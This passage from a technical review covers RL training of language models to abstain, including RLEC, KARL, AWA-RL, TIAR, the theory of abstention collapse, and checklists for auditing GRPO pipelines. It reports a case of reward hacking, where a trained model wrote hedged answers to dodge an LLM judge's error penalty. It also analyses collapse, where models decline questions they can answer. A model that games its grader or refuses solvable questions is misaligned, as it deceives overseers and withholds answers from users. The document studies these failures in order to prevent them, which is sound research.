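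Earlier attempts to train this ability also failed or had weak effects. Wu and colleagues first put the threshold in the prompt and applied a matching penalty. This had no effect, and they blamed the noise from training on so many thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty between 0 and 10 while training a single model on MATH. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points with the stated penalty, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the varied penalties, did slightly better. They suggested that one model may lack the capacity to learn every threshold.

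He and colleagues argue that the method of Wu and colleagues failed because dividing by the standard deviation hid the difference in penalties, so the model had little reason to behave differently at targets of 0.1 and 0.9. Their own method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), makes three changes.

It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This restores the effect of the penalty, but the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the target t approaches 1, so groups with high targets can dominate the updates and make training unstable.

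To control this, RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a given target by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b is a number the designer chooses. An abstention still earns 0, and the average reward for answering becomes

(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹(q − t).

This is positive exactly when q is above t, so the scaling doesn't change the threshold. It changes only how strongly each target affects the update:

| Target t | Right, b = 0 | Wrong, b = 0 | Right, b = 1 | Wrong, b = 1 |
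|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the large differences between penalties help the model learn to distinguish the targets, and later the smaller rewards keep the updates stable.

### Results with changing targets

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, with 15,000 mathematics problems from the *DAPO* set and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence met the target, and otherwise to box "I am not sure." Most targets were random values between 0 and 0.9.

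As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the trained model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. He and colleagues also trained a model with the earlier method of Wu and colleagues, and that model's abstention rate again hardly changed with the target.

The model's accuracy responds to the target but doesn't always reach it. When the target was 90%, accuracy was 81%. The shortfall depends on the subject. He and colleagues measured the average amount by which accuracy fell below the target, counting zero whenever the model met it. On GSM8K there was no shortfall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, the average shortfall was 0.381, almost as large as the 0.389 for a model trained with the ordinary binary reward. The model got fewer than 5% of those questions right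 when it had to answer them all, and it evidently couldn't separate those it would get right from the rest.

Learning to decline only slightly reduced the model's ability to answer correctly. When the target was 0 and the model had to answer, it got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for the model trained with the binary reward.

The target also gives fairly fine control over abstention. When He and colleagues raised it in steps of 0.01 on problems from the AIME competition, the abstention rate rose steadily. At low targets, wrong answers disappeared while right answers hardly changed, so the model was declining mostly where it would have been wrong. The trend continued up to a target of 0.95, slightly beyond the range used in training.

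The researchers also tested the changes separately. When they put the division back, the model abstained at nearly the same rate at every target, which is the best evidence for their explanation. But removing the division wasn't enough by itself. With b fixed at 1, the abstention rate was again nearly the same at every target. At that setting, a right answer always scores 1 point more than a wrong one, so a group without abstentions produces the same update whatever the target.

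The case for the schedule is weaker. Fixing b at 0 or 0.5 gave slightly smaller shortfalls than raising it gradually. The schedule's main advantage was higher accuracy on AIME when the model had to answer (19.8%, compared with about 16%). But that test has only 30 problems, and each setting had only one training run. A designer could reasonably start with a fixed b of 0.5, although with that setting the model took about 400 steps to distinguish the targets clearly.

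The division also can't explain the weak result of Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained their varying-penalty model without it. Their model may have needed more training, though nobody has tested this. They trained for only 150 steps, while He and colleagues trained for nearly 600 and saw the highest target separate from the others only around the middle of the run.

A designer could instead train the model to state its confidence, as RLCR does, and withhold answers whose confidence is below the target, t. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy, but RLCR scored higher (0.235 against 0.214) when a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one −t. With a 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC did better on both measures, scoring 0.261 against 0.236. RLCR also reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a user who raised the target from 0.81 to 0.89 would have seen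 no change.

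## When a reward for abstention makes the model decline everything

A reward for abstention can cause abstention collapse, in which the model declines nearly everything, including problems it can solve. This risk is probably the strongest practical argument for leaving abstention unrewarded. A model that guesses too much still gives some right answers and learns from them, but a collapsed model rarely answers, and it stops learning because a group of sampled responses made up only of refusals produces no update.

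Sometimes the payoffs explain why a model stops answering. In the grade-school runs that ended in near-total abstention, declining everything earned more than answering everything. But models also stop answering problems on which an answer clearly earns more than a refusal, which the payoff for a single problem can't explain.

### Groups of refusals and wrong answers

When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, they saw the early stage of a collapse, with refusals rising quickly and the share of right answers falling. To find out why, they sampled a group of eight responses to each question from Llama before this training, and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and sorted the groups by the kinds of response they contained. Only groups that mix refusals with other responses teach the model how often to decline. In most of those groups, all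 the responses that weren't refusals were wrong.

Such groups reinforce declining, so most of the early training signal about declining favours it, before the model has had time to find more correct answers. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

Their account is incomplete, because declining is often the right response to a question the model keeps getting wrong. These groups do harm only if the refusals spread to questions the model could have answered.

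The evidence for total collapse is also limited. When Gao and colleagues compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 questions, accuracy dropped early with all three, but only the run with batches of 64 reached 100% abstention. Smaller batches make each update noisier and, for a fixed set of questions, increase the number of updates. Either effect could have caused the collapse.

### Paying for a refusal only when no answer is right

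The KARL method makes the reward for declining depend on the other responses in the group. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn 1, while refusals and errors earn −1. If none is correct, refusals earn 1 and errors earn −1.

With this reward, a refusal now always has a negative advantage in groups with a right answer. In groups that contain only refusals and errors, a refusal gets the same advantage as under the three-way reward after the division by the standard deviation, so training pushes the model towards declining just as strongly.

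The reward for abstention also becomes easier to earn as the model declines more often, because a solvable question is more likely to look unsolvable when there are fewer attempts at it. Suppose the model gets a question right in 20% of its attempts. In a group of eight responses, the chance that every attempt fails is 21% with seven attempts, 41% with four, and 80% with one.

KARL therefore splits training into two halves:

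1. In the first half, 50% of the questions use a plain binary reward, under which groups of refusals and errors have no effect. The other 50% use the group-dependent reward, which keeps some refusals alive.
2. In the second half, every question uses the group-dependent reward, which turns persistent errors into refusals.

The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions.

| Training | Llama, right | Llama, declined | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, declined | Qwen, wrong |
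|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Of the three, only KARL gives both models more right answers and fewer refusals than the three-way reward while still leaving them able to decline. It also produces more errors. About 60% of the answers Llama adds under KARL are right, and about 43% of those Qwen adds. If an error subtracts as much as a right answer adds, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward for Llama (26.0 points against 23.4) and lower for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a reliability score that penalizes heavy abstention more.

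The other Llama runs show that the outcome depends heavily on the first stage. With the group-dependent reward from the start, the model got 36.0% right and declined 50.0%, close to the result of the three-way reward. With a purely binary reward in the first stage, it ended with no refusals, because by the second stage it no longer produced any to reinforce.

The method also needs large enough groups and hard enough questions. With four responses per group instead of eight, the share of right answers fell to 32.2%, because a small group often contains no right answer even when the model could have found one. When the researchers trained only on questions the model already got right about 90% of the time, it declined 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. A difficulty filter that removes never-solved problems would shift a training set toward easier questions.

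### How refusals spread to solvable problems

Che and colleagues offer an explanation for the spread. They treat the model as first deciding whether to answer. Let p be the probability that it answers, and let v be the log-odds of answering, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the quantity that training moves. As before, an answer earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average, where q is its chance of being right and λ the error penalty, and a refusal earns 0. Many recipes also subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, to keep the model near its starting point. The key result takes four steps:

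1. When v rises slightly, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p).
2. The average reward is pm, so it changes at a rate of p(1 − p)m.
3. For a choice between two options, the KL divergence changes with p at a rate of v − v₀, where v₀ is the starting value of v.
4. By step 1, it therefore changes with v at a rate of p(1 − p)(v − v₀).

The total force on v is

p(1 − p)[m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model answers less often, the reward and the penalty that should pull the model back both lose influence.

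The KL penalty also takes very little reward away from a model that has collapsed into declining everything. If the model used to answer 88% of the time, the divergence reaches only about 2.1. With β at 0.001, the value Gao and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.002 points of reward. Swapping the two models in the KL term would make the penalty grow without limit as the model stopped answering, so the model would still answer sometimes, but standard recipes don't do this.

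Weak forces alone don't cause a collapse. If every problem had its own separate v, each would settle at v₀ + m/β, and with a small β the model would answer almost exactly the problems that it should. In the analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The problems share parameters, and the signal that distinguishes them has a limited range.
- Declining is an action that the model can choose during training.

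Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 0.82. The model has a 25% chance of being right on four fifths of the problems and a 95% chance on the rest. Weighted by each group's share, answering the hard problems changes the average reward per question by −2.5 points, and answering the easy ones changes it by +0.145. If training mainly adjusts one general tendency to answer, the hard problems lower that tendency about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones raise it, and the model stops answering the easy ones too.

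The collapse is hard to see in the reward curve. In this example, the average reward rises from about −2.4 towards 0 as the model learns to decline everything, which looks like steady improvement. The ideal policy, which answers only the easy problems, would earn just 0.145.

Dynamic sampling doesn't help either. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of its groups of eight contain only refusals, so it takes about 125 groups on average to find one the filter keeps. Che and colleagues prove that the filter doesn't change the expected update from the reward per sampled response.

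For models that write whole responses, the proof assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters and that a single parameter raises or lowers the overall tendency to answer. Che and colleagues state that a generic Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, meets neither assumption, so only their experiments support the theory's conclusions for real models.

### A model that declines what it knows

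The training set was built to match the theory, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model got 15–35% of attempts right on four fifths of the questions and at least 90% on the rest. The penalty was 4.5, and the first token of each response had to mark it as an answer or a refusal. Advantages were computed with the leave-one-out method, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so that division could not have caused a collapse.

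The researchers then tracked 500 unseen easy questions. In all three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it could still get right.

A control run shows that the refusals on easy questions came from the reward signal on the hard ones. When the researchers removed that signal and kept everything else the same, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the main runs, the gradients on a fixed test batch were 0 for the reward and below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the KL penalty. In the control run, the reward gradient was 108.

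A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, although this model started more cautiously and at first answered only about half of the questions it could answer. It collapsed by step 10 and did not recover for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900, and ended with a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The theory predicts such late recoveries, but most of the abstention experiments described so far ran for a few hundred steps at most, so a team running one of that length would see only the collapse.

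The control is strong evidence that refusals can spread from hard questions to easy ones, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers chose a mixture on which answering every question loses a lot of reward, and the model had to decide whether to answer before it wrote any reasoning. A model that works on a problem first has more information for that decision. Che and colleagues list refusals in free text as untested.

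### Search agents and a reward of 0.05

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a collapse that is harder to explain by average losses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a fixed amount. Some agents went straight into reinforcement learning. Others had a "cold start", in which they first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

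The table gives averages over three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The adaptive rows show the method that the researchers propose.

| Start | Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from scratch | refusal earns 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| from scratch | refusal earns 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| from scratch | 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 52.2% | 17.3% |
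| from scratch | adaptive reward | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| cold start | refusal earns 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| cold start | refusal earns 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| cold start | 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 1.8% | 42.5% |
| cold start | adaptive reward | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

With a reward of 0.05 for declining and no penalty for errors, declining is the better choice only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%. An agent that can learn to get half the questions right should almost never decline.

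The agent probably came to decline everything because it couldn't yet answer the questions when training began. It had to learn to search, combine documents and format its answer, whereas refusing takes one short phrase. Until it learns those skills, many groups contain only refusals and errors. Training standardizes rewards within each group, so keeping the reward for refusing small doesn't prevent the collapse. In a group of 16 with two refusals and 14 errors, each refusal gets a standardized reward of +2.65, the same as each of two right answers would get in an otherwise wrong group. These runs used no KL penalty, so the collapse wasn't caused by one failing.

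After a cold start, the agent kept answering even when a refusal earned a reward of 0.2, and it still answered more than half the questions when the reward was 0.8. Adding unanswerable questions hardly changed its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues see this as stubborn overconfidence, which is plausible because the agent had learned from successful searches and rarely declined. But the figures come from ordinary benchmark questions, where a low refusal rate would be a good result if the agent had learned to decline the unanswerable ones.

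Their remedy, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), sets a separate reward for each question and adjusts it during training:

1. Measure how often an agent trained without a reward for refusing gets each question right. Call this rate s, with a minimum of 0.05.
2. Set the reward for refusing to 1 − s^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A lower γ encourages more answers.
3. Compare the share of refusals in recent batches with the share that these rewards imply. Lower the reward if the agent declines too often, down to −1 if it declines everything, and raise it if the agent declines too rarely.

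With γ at 0.2, the setting in the table, the model receives a reward of 0.37 for refusing a question that the earlier agent solved 10% of the time, 0.13 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. Declining therefore has a higher expected reward than answering on questions with a success rate below about 25%.

The adjustment in step 3 curbs refusals, but it has to work early, because once every response in a group is a refusal, even a reward of −1 creates no advantage. In these experiments it did, and refusal rates levelled off within 20 to 30 steps. After a cold start, the adaptive reward produced a share of right answers 4.1 points higher than the fixed reward of 0.2 did, with nearly the same share of errors.

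### Why many runs do not collapse

Models trained with three-way rewards often don't collapse completely, as in *TruthRL*. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL*'s data may not meet their first condition, since the penalty was only 1. In their simulations, a model with an average success chance of 55% collapsed at a penalty of 4.5 but not at a penalty of 1, where the threshold is 50%.

Comparing starting accuracy with the threshold accounts for many of the differences between experiments:

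| Training run | Accuracy at the start, when answering | Threshold | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues, 1.5B | about 46% | 82% | nearly all |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, highest penalty | 70% | 90% | 99% or more |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen | 34% | 50% | 83% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite | about 47% | 50% | 78% |
| *TruthRL*, Llama with documents | 53% | 50% | 24% |
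| Jha and colleagues, Qwen | about 67% | 50% | 16% |

The runs that began below the threshold declined at least half the questions, while those that began above it declined at most a quarter. A weak model should decline many questions, so high abstention isn't always a failure.

A model whose accuracy starts below the threshold doesn't always collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models kept answering easier puzzles even at a threshold of 91%, perhaps because hard puzzles look different from easy ones. Conversely, the search agents collapsed even at a threshold of 5%, probably because their accuracy in the first few steps was what mattered.

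Bottman and Oblomkov come closest to a controlled test, using a logic task in which the model says whether a conclusion follows from given rules. Claiming that it follows earns a small, certain reward. Showing that it doesn't earns more, but only if a checker accepts the demonstration. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the safe claim serves as the equivalent of "I don't know". With one set of rewards, a model with a success rate of 66% mostly shifted to the safe claim, and after 160 steps it tried to show that the conclusion didn't follow on only 20–47% of these problems. After extra training had raised its success rate to 77%, it tried on 78–82% under the same rewards. Both results held in all three runs.

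A run can also avoid collapse if the model improves during training. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs that began below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, but five of the nine checker runs did not.

### Choosing a repair

These results suggest rewarding attempts generously until the model improves, then reducing their advantage. For abstention, the error penalty would start low and rise once the model's accuracy is above the new threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this schedule only on the logic task. On abstention, it would face the problem that arose in KARL with a purely binary first stage, because a model that has stopped declining produces no refusals for the later penalty to reinforce.

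Another proposal, *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), changes the advantages and leaves the rewards alone. It starts from the usual three-way reward, lets GRPO calculate the advantages, and then adds 1 − 2h to the advantage of each refusal, where h is the share of the group's attempts that are right. Adding the same amount to the reward would also shift the group's mean and weaken the push towards rare right answers.

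TIAR makes refusals more sensitive to difficulty, but it doesn't guard against collapse. It lowers the refusals' advantage from −0.30 to −0.63 in a group with four right answers, two refusals and two errors, but raises it from +1.73 to +2.73 in a group with two refusals and six errors. That increase strengthens the push toward refusal that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

TIAR's measured gains are mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it improved a combined score for abstention on 17 of the 31 test sets in *AbstentionBench*, and accuracy on 11 of 24. The plain three-way reward hadn't collapsed in the 20 training steps either. Each setting had only one run, and a version with 0.3 times the adjustment did worse than both the full adjustment and no adjustment, which suggests that results vary widely between runs.

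Che and colleagues remove the choice to decline from training. The model answers every question, a small added component estimates its confidence, and the system withholds low-confidence answers only when people use it. The reward adds a Brier term to the point for a right answer, as RLCR does, but gives correctness a weight α above 1. With an honest confidence, the average reward is

1 + (α − 1)q + q².

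With equal weights (α = 1), raising q from 0 to 0.1 gains only 0.01, so there is little incentive to improve on problems the model almost never solves. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the gain is 0.11.

On the mixture that caused the collapse, this training had the opposite effect. On questions the 1.5B model could usually solve, the share that passed the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. In one run with the 7B model, it reached 98%. The confidence came from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that confidence written in the response would work as well.

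| Repair | What it relies on | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| KARL | groups large enough to reveal what the model can solve, and enough hard questions | a first stage that is too one-sided removes all refusals |
| AWA-RL | success rates measured in advance | training and testing an ordinary agent first |
| TIAR | a run that would not collapse anyway | a stronger push to decline when every attempt fails |
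| low penalty first, higher penalty later | a model that improves enough to pass the final threshold | regular accuracy checks, and no test yet on abstention |
| confidence report | confidence that tracks correctness | a separate system must withhold answers, and the model never practises declining |

For questions that are merely too hard, the confidence report looks like the safest choice, because the model can't decline during training. It works less well for unanswerable questions, because the model still has to produce an answer where none exists, and the user can't tell from a low number that a premise is missing. A team that wants the model to point out the missing premise has to let it decline during training, and then needs one of the other safeguards. No published experiment compares the safeguards on the same model and data.

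## Checking a pipeline for a reward that reaches the model

A reward for abstention affects a model only if the training set contains problems worth declining, the model sometimes declines them, the grader scores declining higher than a wrong answer, and the group is not discarded before the update. All four conditions must hold, so a team can fix one and see no change because another still fails. The checks below follow the order of the pipeline, and the first four need no training run.

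1. Send a fixed set of canned responses to the grader and tabulate the rewards.
2. Count the problems on which declining is the best-paid response.
3. Count the problems that the difficulty filter removed.
4. Read the condition under which the training code discards a group.
5. Log how many groups mix correct, wrong and declined responses.
6. Test the model before and after training on unanswerable, too-hard and easy problems, with and without an offered way to decline.

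### Canned responses

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual page for the TRL library, shows how to test reward functions by calling them on a few made-up responses, which takes seconds and needs no model. One of its example functions returns 1 if the boxed text equals the stored answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the rewards that follow from this function's code for the blackboard problem and for the version without "from 1". The stored answer is 7 for the first and "I don't know" for the second.

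| Canned response | Blackboard problem | Version without "from 1" |
|---|---|---|
| boxed 7 | 1 | 0 |
| boxed 37 | 0 | 0 |
| boxed "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |
| the same, inside a command that marks it as text | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" in prose, no box | 0 | 0 |
| boxed 7, then boxed "I don't know" | 1 | 0 |

In the first column, a refusal earns the same reward as a wrong number, which is the tie this check should find. The second column has a less obvious fault. The function stops reading at the first closing brace, so it cuts off a refusal inside a text command and finds no match. It also uses only the first box, so a model that boxes an answer and then boxes a refusal gets no credit for the refusal.

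Leaving the stored answer blank for unanswerable problems would be worse, because the function treats a missing box as blank text. Every response to those problems without a box would then earn a reward of 1, including any cut off by the length limit.

The canned responses should go through the whole grading path, with rows from the real data set. Another example on the same page uses one reward function for mathematics and one for programming. The data set labels its programming problems "code", but the programming function looks for "coding", so neither function scores them. Calling the programming function with the label it expects would not reveal the mistake. A team that adds a separate function for unanswerable problems could easily make the same mistake.

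The table should record the reward after any formatting bonus, length penalty or rescaling, because each of these can restore the tie between refusals and wrong answers or put refusals lower.

If a language model does the grading, the set also needs ambiguous responses, such as "It could be 7, but I don't know". Gao and colleagues found that when a judge sorted responses into correct, incorrect and declined, the trained model learned to write responses of this kind. The judge could mark them correct if they contained the right answer and uncertain if they didn't, so the model avoided the error penalty. Gao and colleagues instead count any response containing a phrase like "I don't know" as an abstention and send only the rest to the judge. This stops the model from avoiding the penalty that way, but it also counts a correct answer as an abstention if it includes an honest "I don't know" about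 some detail.

### Counting the problems where declining pays

If the reward is binary and there are no stored refusals, the count in the second check is zero. The audit can stop there, because no later step can add a reward for declining.

If the team stores "I don't know" as an answer, the count is the number of rows that contain it in exactly the form the grader accepts. With a three-way reward, the count is the number of unanswerable problems plus the number of answerable ones on which the model's chance of being right is below the answering threshold. The pass rates from the difficulty filter give a rough estimate of that chance.

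Counting such problems before and after the difficulty filter shows how many it removed. A team that kept only the surviving problems will have to run the filter again on a sample of the originals. It should then read some of the rejected problems to avoid restoring the faulty ones.

Gao and colleagues found little sign that keeping hard problems in the training data lowers accuracy. After they trained Llama with KARL on questions it had got right only about 10% of the time, it got 43.0% of the test questions right and declined 38.6%. After training on the ordinary mixture, it got 42.7% right and declined 40.6%. These were short factual questions, though, and the results may differ for hard mathematics.

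### Finding the rule that discards groups

In verl, `filter_groups.metric` should not be set to `acc` if the pipeline uses a three-way reward. In NVIDIA's NeMo RL, `use_dynamic_sampling` turns on a filter that compares rewards. A team can test either filter by running a hand-built group of two refusals and six wrong answers through it.

The number of generation rounds per update is an indirect way to monitor the same step. verl's example draws 1,536 problems at a time to fill a batch of 512. After ten rounds without enough usable groups, it stops with the message "Generated too many. Please check your data." The run fails if fewer than about 3.3% of groups pass the filter. An abstention collapse can produce this error even when the data is good, since nearly every group then contains only refusals.

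NVIDIA logs the number of rounds as `dynamic_sampling_num_gen_batches`. If the batch still isn't full at the limit, the run stops with an error, and the guide suggests changing the batch or group size or reconsidering how complex the data is. A team that responds by removing hard problems would undo its fix to the difficulty filter.

### Logging what each group contains

The standard metrics in training libraries don't separate refusals from errors. In TRL, `frac_reward_zero_std` is the fraction of samples whose group has identical rewards. It approaches 1 whether the model solves everything, fails everything or declines everything. `reward_std` measures the spread of rewards over the whole batch. If half the groups contain only correct answers, which earn 1, and the other half contain only wrong answers, which earn −1, `reward_std` is about 1, even though the model learns nothing from any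 group.

Sorting groups by the outcomes they contain, as Gao and colleagues did, is more informative than counting the different rewards in each group, as He and colleagues did. Counting isn't enough because a group with two rewards may contain refusals and errors, right answers and refusals, or right answers and errors, and only the first mix favours declining.

A team can add this record from inside the reward function. In TRL, the function can call `log_extra` to add each response's outcome label to the table of completions, and `log_metric` to plot the share of refusals over time. Hugging Face warns that in distributed training every process must log the same set of names, so a process with no refusals should log a zero. The team should save the labels with their prompts, both before and after the group filter, so that it can reassemble the groups later.

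The combinations below point to different faults.

| What the logs show | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| refusals have the same advantage as wrong answers in their group, and become rarer | the grader pays both the same |
| no refusals in thousands of responses, even at the first step | the model doesn't sample them |
| refusals occur, but hardly any group is all wrong, even at the first step | the difficulty filter removed the hard problems |
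| groups of refusals and errors exist before the group filter but not after it | the group filter counts right answers |
| groups made up only of refusals spread, and the average reward rises towards 0 | abstention collapse |
| many responses reach the length limit | the model may run out of room before it can answer or decline |

For the last fault, TRL logs the share of truncated responses as `completions/clipped_ratio`. TRL's default limit is only 256 tokens per response, which could easily cut off a refusal that follows a page of work. According to verl's (2025) guide to training a large Qwen model, a share above 0.1 often means too much truncation.

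### Never sampled, or sampled and not paid

A model can end with an abstention rate of zero either because it never samples a refusal or because the refusals it samples earn no reward. The team can tell which happened by looking at the canned responses and at the refusals in the first training steps.

If the canned refusal scores higher than a wrong answer but the model produces no refusals, the reward is sound but has no refusals to reinforce. The team can fix this with a prompt that offers a way to decline, or with some worked examples of declining. If the model does produce refusals at the start but the canned refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, the team needs to repair the grader.

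The timing of the check matters because the second fault turns into the first, as it did in the KARL run with a purely binary first stage. Someone who read only the logs from that run's second stage would likely conclude that the model had never learned to decline, when the first stage had removed the behaviour.

The sample also has to be large enough. If N independent responses contain no refusals, the true refusal rate is probably below 3/N, at 95% confidence. For a thousand groups of eight responses, that limit is about 0.04%. The responses should be sampled at the same temperature as in training. Gao and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A model that declines a question in a fifth of its samples might never decline it under greedy decoding.

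### Tests before and after training

The last check needs three sets of problems that the team has kept out of training. The unanswerable set should have human labels, as UMWP does. The too-hard set should contain sound problems that the starting model failed in many attempts, and the easy set should contain problems it nearly always solved.

Removing evidence, as in the altered HotpotQA questions, is an easier way to make questions unanswerable. But a model may still have memorized the answer, so a correct response isn't necessarily a lucky guess.

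Each set needs two prompts. One should not mention declining, like the plain prompt that He and colleagues used for ordinary training, which tells the model to put its final answer in a box. The other should offer a way to decline, as their RLEC prompt does. If refusals rise only with the second prompt, the model has learned to decline when offered the option, and users who don't mention it will still get guesses.

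| Change in refusals after training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| up on unanswerable problems only | the model looks for defects but still guesses when a sound problem is too hard |
| up on unanswerable and too-hard problems | the reward works as intended |
| up on all three sets | the model has become too cautious, or has collapsed |
| down on all three sets | declining earned too little, or its reward never reached the update |

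The too-hard set changes as the model improves, so the team should also test the model on that set with a prompt that requires an answer. If the model now gets many of those problems right when it has to answer, it is withholding useful answers when it declines them.

In verl, `trainer.val_before_train` runs the tests before the first update, and another setting controls the number of attempts per problem. The guide suggests 64 attempts for small test sets. It also suggests starting by logging ten test responses, but that is too few to check for refusals, because a model that declines 5% of the time will produce no refusals in ten responses about 60% of the time.

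### An invented example with 10,000 problems

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 10,000 candidate problems, and its model samples eight responses to each. There are three kinds of problem:

| Kind | Problems | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solvable | 6,000 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| hard | 3,000 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| unanswerable | 1,000 | 0% | 15% | 85% |

The original pipeline uses a binary reward. Its difficulty filter keeps problems with one to seven right answers in eight attempts. Its group filter also requires one to seven right answers.

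A group can reinforce declining if it reaches the update and a refusal in it has a positive advantage. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, this requires at least one refusal and more wrong answers than right ones. The table shows the number of such groups in one pass through the data, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Pipeline | Hard problems | Unanswerable problems | Total | Share of groups in the update |
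|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| three-way reward in the grader | 230 | 0 | 230 | 4% |
| and a difficulty filter that keeps never-solved problems | 690 | 0 | 690 | 11% |
| and a group filter that compares rewards | 2,180 | 730 | 2,910 | 34% |

In the original pipeline, a refusal never earns more than a wrong answer, so the count is zero. Repairing the grader makes a refusal earn more than a wrong answer, but the difficulty filter has already removed all the unanswerable problems and about 1,990 of the hard ones. The group filter then requires each group to contain a right answer. Only 23% of the groups for the remaining 1,010 hard problems contain a right answer, a refusal, and more wrong answers than right ones.

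Repairing the difficulty filter brings back all 3,000 hard problems and triples the count. It also brings back the unanswerable problems, but they still contribute nothing because their groups never contain a right answer. Repairing the group filter lets those groups through, along with the groups from hard problems in which every answer was wrong.

If a team repaired both filters but kept the binary reward, the count would still be zero. The count also depends on how often the model declines. If it declined to answer hard and unanswerable problems 0.1% of the time instead of 15%, the fully repaired pipeline would contain only about 30 such groups, and the team would need to change the prompt or add examples of declining.

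The repairs also raise the risk of collapse. About 62% of the model's answers are right on the problems that pass the original difficulty filter. Keeping the never-solved problems lowers this to about 45%, below the 50% threshold for an error penalty of 1, so a model that couldn't tell the three kinds apart would earn more reward by declining everything. The team could keep fewer of the restored problems or start with a penalty of 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 33%. The lower penalty would have its full effect only if the algorithm doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Either way, the team should watch refusals on the easy test set from the first few steps, while the groups still contain answers to learn from.
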